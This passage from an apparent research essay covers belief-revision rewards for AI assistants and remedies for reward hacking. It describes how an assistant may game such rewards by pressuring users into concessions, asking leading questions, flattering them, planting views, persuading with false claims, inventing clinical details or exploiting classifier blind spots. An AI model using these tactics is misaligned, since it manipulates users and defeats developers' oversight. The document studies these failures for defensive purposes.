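The most direct change is to base the reward only on what users report privately, not on what they type in the chat. The assistant then gains nothing by asking for a concession that the private report doesn't support. The developer keeps the report form out of the model's context and rewards net change from a baseline. Doing this with people costs about $2 a conversation. Hidden questions like those in PROBE-RPO are a cheaper substitute, but they are only as reliable as the simulated user that answers them.

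Hiding the form from the assistant doesn't stop it from influencing users' answers. During training, the assistant might happen to write, "I'd put that claim at about 20 out of 100." If users who read this give lower ratings, the algorithm will reinforce that kind of statement, even though the assistant has never seen the form. The developer can make this harder by randomly assigning users to rate the claim, rate its opposite or choose between written options, but a confident falsehood would still sway the answers on every version of the form.

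### Penalising requests and pressure

A developer who must keep a transcript-based reward can reduce it whenever the assistant uses a suspect tactic. The developer can use a classifier to count requests for concessions, and a private form to ask users how free they felt to disagree. The form may reveal pressure that no single message shows, such as an assistant answering every objection at length until the user gives in.

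Penalizing an assistant when users say they felt pressured would miss some kinds of influence, because people don't always notice what influenced them and flattery rarely feels like pressure. It would also discourage the assistant from insisting on something important. For example, a transplant patient who wants to skip a dose may feel pressured when the assistant warns her again about organ rejection, even though the warning is right.

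### The three tactics with a penalty or a larger β

In the invented example with three tactics, training increased concessions but reduced real changes of mind. Suppose the developer subtracts a penalty c whenever the assistant asks for a concession or uses leading questions, whether or not the user concedes. Assume that a classifier recognises both tactics perfectly, users respond to each tactic as before, and training reaches its ideal end point. The average reward for plain argument stays at 0.2, but it falls to 0.4 − c for a request and 0.6 − c for leading questions.

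With c = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the three rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The earlier formula gives the tactics weights of 6.65, 0.08 and 0.15, so plain argument makes up 97% of the new mix. The table compares this mix with those from a smaller penalty and from a larger β with no penalty.

| Training | Plain argument | Argument plus request | Leading questions | Concessions per 100 | Real changes per 100 | Concessions that are backed |
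|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% | 2% | 22.4 | 15.8 | 71% |
| β = 0.1, no penalty | 35% | 23% | 42% | 41.5 | 11.8 | 28% |
| β = 0.1, penalty 0.2 | 80% | 7% | 13% | 26.7 | 14.7 | 55% |
| β = 0.1, penalty 0.4 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 21.1 | 15.8 | 75% |
| β = 0.5, no penalty | 85% | 11% | 4% | 23.9 | 15.6 | 65% |
| β = 1, no penalty | 88% | 10% | 3% | 23.1 | 15.7 | 68% |

The larger penalty halves the number of concessions and cuts unbacked ones from 29.7 to 5.3 per 100 conversations. It also nearly eliminates requests for concessions, which produced as many real changes of mind as plain argument. Applying it to every leading question would also penalise Socratic questioning.

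A larger β protects real changes almost as well, but only by keeping the assistant close to its untrained state. The untrained assistant's mix has more real changes than any mix produced by training without a penalty, so if β is the only remedy, the best choice in this example is not to train at all.

Neither remedy beats the untrained assistant by any useful amount, because the example contains no better way of arguing for it to learn. Suppose that in 2% of conversations the assistant answers the user's own reason for her belief, which produces 40 concessions and 36 real changes per 100 such conversations, and that plain argument falls to 88%. The untrained assistant now produces 16.2 real changes per 100 conversations overall. Training with β = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.4 raises this to 18.6, but training with β = 1 leaves it at 16.2, because a large β limits the growth of good tactics as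 well as bad ones.

The penalty's weak point is the classifier. In the earlier example with three tactics and a penalty of 0.4, suppose the classifier catches every request but misses half of leading questions. If it misses them at random, their average penalty is 0.2, and the assistant produces 14.6 real changes per 100 conversations. But if it misses the same half every time because they are of a kind it can't detect, those questions keep their full reward of 0.6. Leading questions then grow to 38% of the mix, and real changes fall to 12.2, hardly better than with no penalty. The classifier would have the same accuracy in both cases if tested before training.

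### Making the reward a constraint

In Meta's experiment with love reactions, Han and colleagues combined the rewards in fixed proportions, so a higher love reward could make up for lower helpfulness. They suggest, but didn't test, counting the love reward only when a reply also scores highly on helpfulness, which should allow "bye" when a user is leaving but not on every turn.

The developer could also turn the belief-revision reward into a minimum, training for helpfulness and requiring, say, 25 concessions per 100 conversations. Concessions above the minimum would earn nothing. If the three-tactic assistant reaches that minimum while staying as close as possible to its original mix, it produces 15.4 real changes. That is much better than 11.8 but still fewer than before training, because the assistant uses the easiest concessions to reach the minimum. The developer also has to guess the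 right minimum. If most users are right to begin with, the assistant can reach a high minimum only by gaming concessions.

### Using several detectors

A policy that learns to fool one detector may not fool another. Suppose a user writes "good point, but I'm not convinced", and a phrase list, a trained classifier and a language model score this 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, but a cautious developer can use the lowest score, 0.2, as the reward. An uncertainty-aware reward model similarly gives less reward when its estimate is unreliable. Both methods will also give the assistant less reward when users express a real change of mind in unusual words.

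Adding detectors reduces misreadings of what users said, but it does little about concessions that users didn't mean, because all the detectors read the same transcript.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to improve the reward model itself. Theirs, called InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers before scoring it. Training keeps information that predicts which of two responses people preferred and discards the rest, by maximising

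I(S; Y) − w × I(X; S | Y)

X is the pair of responses, S is their compressed form, and Y is people's preference. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and w sets the penalty for keeping irrelevant detail.

In this compressed form, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with this distance. Unlike a KL penalty, it lets the wording change as long as the compressed form stays close to those of the earlier responses. The share of outlying responses can also be used to detect reward hacking during training.

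GPT-4 judged the results on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one set of helpfulness questions, Llama 2 trained with InfoRM beat Llama 2 trained with a standard reward model 58.5% to 13.9%, with the rest tied. Its lead was smaller against Llama 2 trained with an averaged group of reward models, 49.2% to 15.3%. On a set of harmlessness questions, however, Qwen2.5 trained with InfoRM lost to Qwen2.5 trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty, 29.7% to 37.8%, and won only with the distance penalty added.

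These experiments tested preferences between answers and did not measure users' beliefs. The method also relies on correct labels. If the labels record concessions, InfoRM would probably keep information about questions like "Have I changed your mind?" because they predict concessions. Leading questions are also common in ordinary conversation, so they may not be outliers.

### Choosing which conversations to check

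Private reports are better labels but expensive, so it matters which conversations the developer collects them for. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies a cheap judge that a developer corrects with a few expensive labels before training on it. Developers usually choose the outputs to label from those the current model produces, so they miss the judge's mistakes on rare outputs that training later makes common.

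In their method, *envelope sampling*, the developer works out what a model optimised for the uncorrected judge would produce, then samples from those outputs, giving extra weight to the rarer ones. Experts label the sample, and she uses their labels to correct the judge before training the original model with it. The researchers prove that this way of sampling minimises a worst-case bound on the harm from the judge's remaining errors. The proof assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which a developer usually can't verify.

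In one test, a model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. The researchers allowed it only two answers, the correct one and the user's, and told the judge to reward agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% after optimising for the judge (at a training strength corresponding to β = 0.25 in the three-tactic formula). Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

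In the other test, a small model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and the judge scored them for completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. After the researchers corrected the judge with eight ordinary notes, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. With eight envelope notes, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model provided the expert labels, which would normally come from physicians.

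Dandapanthula and colleagues didn't measure anyone's beliefs either. The user's wrong belief was just a sentence in the prompt, and no user replied. But the idea suits a belief-revision reward well. Among 100 conversations with the untrained three-tactic assistant, only about 2 involve leading questions, so private reports from the 100 would reveal almost nothing about that tactic. After training with β = 0.1, about 42 would involve them. The extra weight on rare outputs matters when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts.

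The drawback is that people have to talk to an assistant that the developer has deliberately trained to game them. She would need informed volunteers and, as with corrections based on follow-ups, would have to repeat the exercise when the policy learned a new tactic.

### Monitoring belief revision without training on it

A developer can also leave belief revision out of training and only measure it. Meta's love classifier, for example, was a good predictor of users' reactions before anyone trained a model on it, and Han and colleagues suggest using it to block releases that would make users less satisfied. But the classifier had weaknesses that using it only for measurement wouldn't fix, such as difficulty telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

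As with a detector kept for audits, the developer shouldn't use this metric to choose between checkpoints, because that would be optimising for it manually. The drawback of only monitoring the metric is that nothing in training directly encourages the assistant to help people reconsider.

### Removing the gain from influence

Every remedy that keeps the reward in training lets the assistant gain by changing what users believe. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing that gain. They call part of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples.

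In a simpler example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A penalty for pushing would prevent this, but only if the developer had thought of it. The researchers instead calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent may take the short path.

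The general method uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a similar condition for the outcomes an agent can bring about intentionally. A *path-specific objective* cuts the chain by replacing the delicate part's value with the value it would have had under some default action.

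Cutting the assistant's influence on the user's belief out of a belief-revision reward removes the whole training signal. Let b₀ be the user's baseline belief, b her belief after talking to the assistant, and b* the belief she would have had without the assistant. The reward is |b − b₀|. Replacing b with b* gives |b* − b₀|, which is the same whatever the assistant writes.

If a developer could remove only the paths of influence that run through politeness or deference, and keep those that run through reasons, the training would be very close to rewarding genuine revision. But Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. The audit that removes the assistant's arguments can estimate how many private changes depend on them, but not which ones, so it can't score individual conversations.

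An assistant with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. In a simulated recommender system, path-specific training, which removes that incentive, slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. Yet preferences drifted even under random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its side effects on whatever needs protecting, in this case users' preferences, are unlikely to be bad.

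A related difficulty is that influence can change the standards by which a person judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy content until he has seen some, and then wants more. His first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. An assistant that maximizes the total of these scores will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if the interaction lasts more than two steps.

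"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds problems with all of them. Judging the assistant by the user's final views leaves it free to change those views, and judging it by her initial views can keep them from changing. If the assistant must let her views develop as they would have without it, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples. One of the paper's own proposals allows influence only if every version of the person that could result would consider it at least as good as inaction. This also often leaves inaction as the only option, because those versions may disagree. For example, if an assistant persuades a mother who wants to abolish homework to change her mind, her earlier and later selves may disagree about whether the conversation did her any good.

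The main worry in both papers is that an agent will influence people in order to earn reward for something else. A belief-revision reward reinforces the influence directly, which makes the problem worse.

### Abandoning the reward or keeping a modest version

There is a strong case for no longer rewarding the assistant when users change their minds. A developer can reward most of what she wants from these conversations without knowing whether the user gave in. Judges can score whether the assistant's claims were accurate, whether it addressed the user's actual reason, and whether it disagreed when it should have. Some users will then change their minds, and others will rightly keep their views. The assistant can game these judges too, but it gains no extra reward by wearing a user down. The developer also avoids training a model to be persuasive for its own sake.

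The best argument for keeping some version of the reward for changing users' minds comes from teaching. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. If a pupil thinks that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and still thinks so after an accurate lesson, the tutor has failed but would still score well under a reward for accurate explanations.

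A modest version would pay for users becoming more accurate instead of for any change. For a claim with a settled answer, let t be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let b₀ and b₁ be the user's private ratings before and after, from 0 to 1:

reward = (t − b₀)² − (t − b₁)²

If the pupil's rating of the false claim falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the tutor earns 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. If it rises back to 0.7, the tutor loses 0.40. The tutor also loses reward if it talks a pupil out of a true belief, but loses nothing by leaving a correct pupil alone. The pupil might still adopt the right answer out of deference, so the developer would need transfer questions to check understanding. She should also give this reward a small weight and stop training if an audit finds that pupils' ratings improve but their answers to those questions don't.

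Developers can't use this version for questions such as whether schools should set homework, because they would have to decide the right answer themselves. Monitoring is the better choice for those questions.

The table lists the main forms of gaming, with the measures that detect each one and the measures that don't. It omits a larger β and a minimum number of concessions because they weaken the incentive for every form of gaming without detecting any.

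| Form of gaming | Measures that catch it | Measures that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a concession, or making agreement the quickest way out | Private reports before and after; counts of requests; a question about felt pressure | Better concession detectors; several detectors reading the same transcript |
| Leading questions and forced choices | Private rating of the original claim, if the belief hasn't changed; opposite wordings; removing the arguments | Concession detectors; a penalty whose classifier misses one kind of question |
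| Exaggerating or replacing the user's claim | Private rating of the claim exactly as she first wrote it | A starting point inferred from the transcript |
| Choosing weakly held views | Confidence in the claim, measured beforehand | Private reports of the change alone |
| Planting a view, then correcting it | Net change from a baseline measured before the first message | Net change from an inferred baseline |
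| Planting a view and leaving it | Reading the conversation for what caused the change; scoring accuracy where there is a settled answer | Private reports, even with a measured baseline |
| Moving a view back and forth | Paying only for net change | Paying for every movement |
| Targeting deferential users | Separate results for those users | Averages across all users; standard safety benchmarks |
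| Exploiting a simulated user | A persuader that only repeats its conclusion; tests with real people | Rising reward in training; a second simulated user with the same weakness |
| Persuading with false claims | Fact-checking; correcting the claims and asking again | Private reports; follow-ups weeks later |
| Supplying the user's explanation | Transfer questions; checking which ideas came from the assistant | A rubric applied to the explanation alone |
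| Flattery alongside a sound argument | Randomly leaving out the argument | Private reports; follow-ups; explanations and transfer questions |
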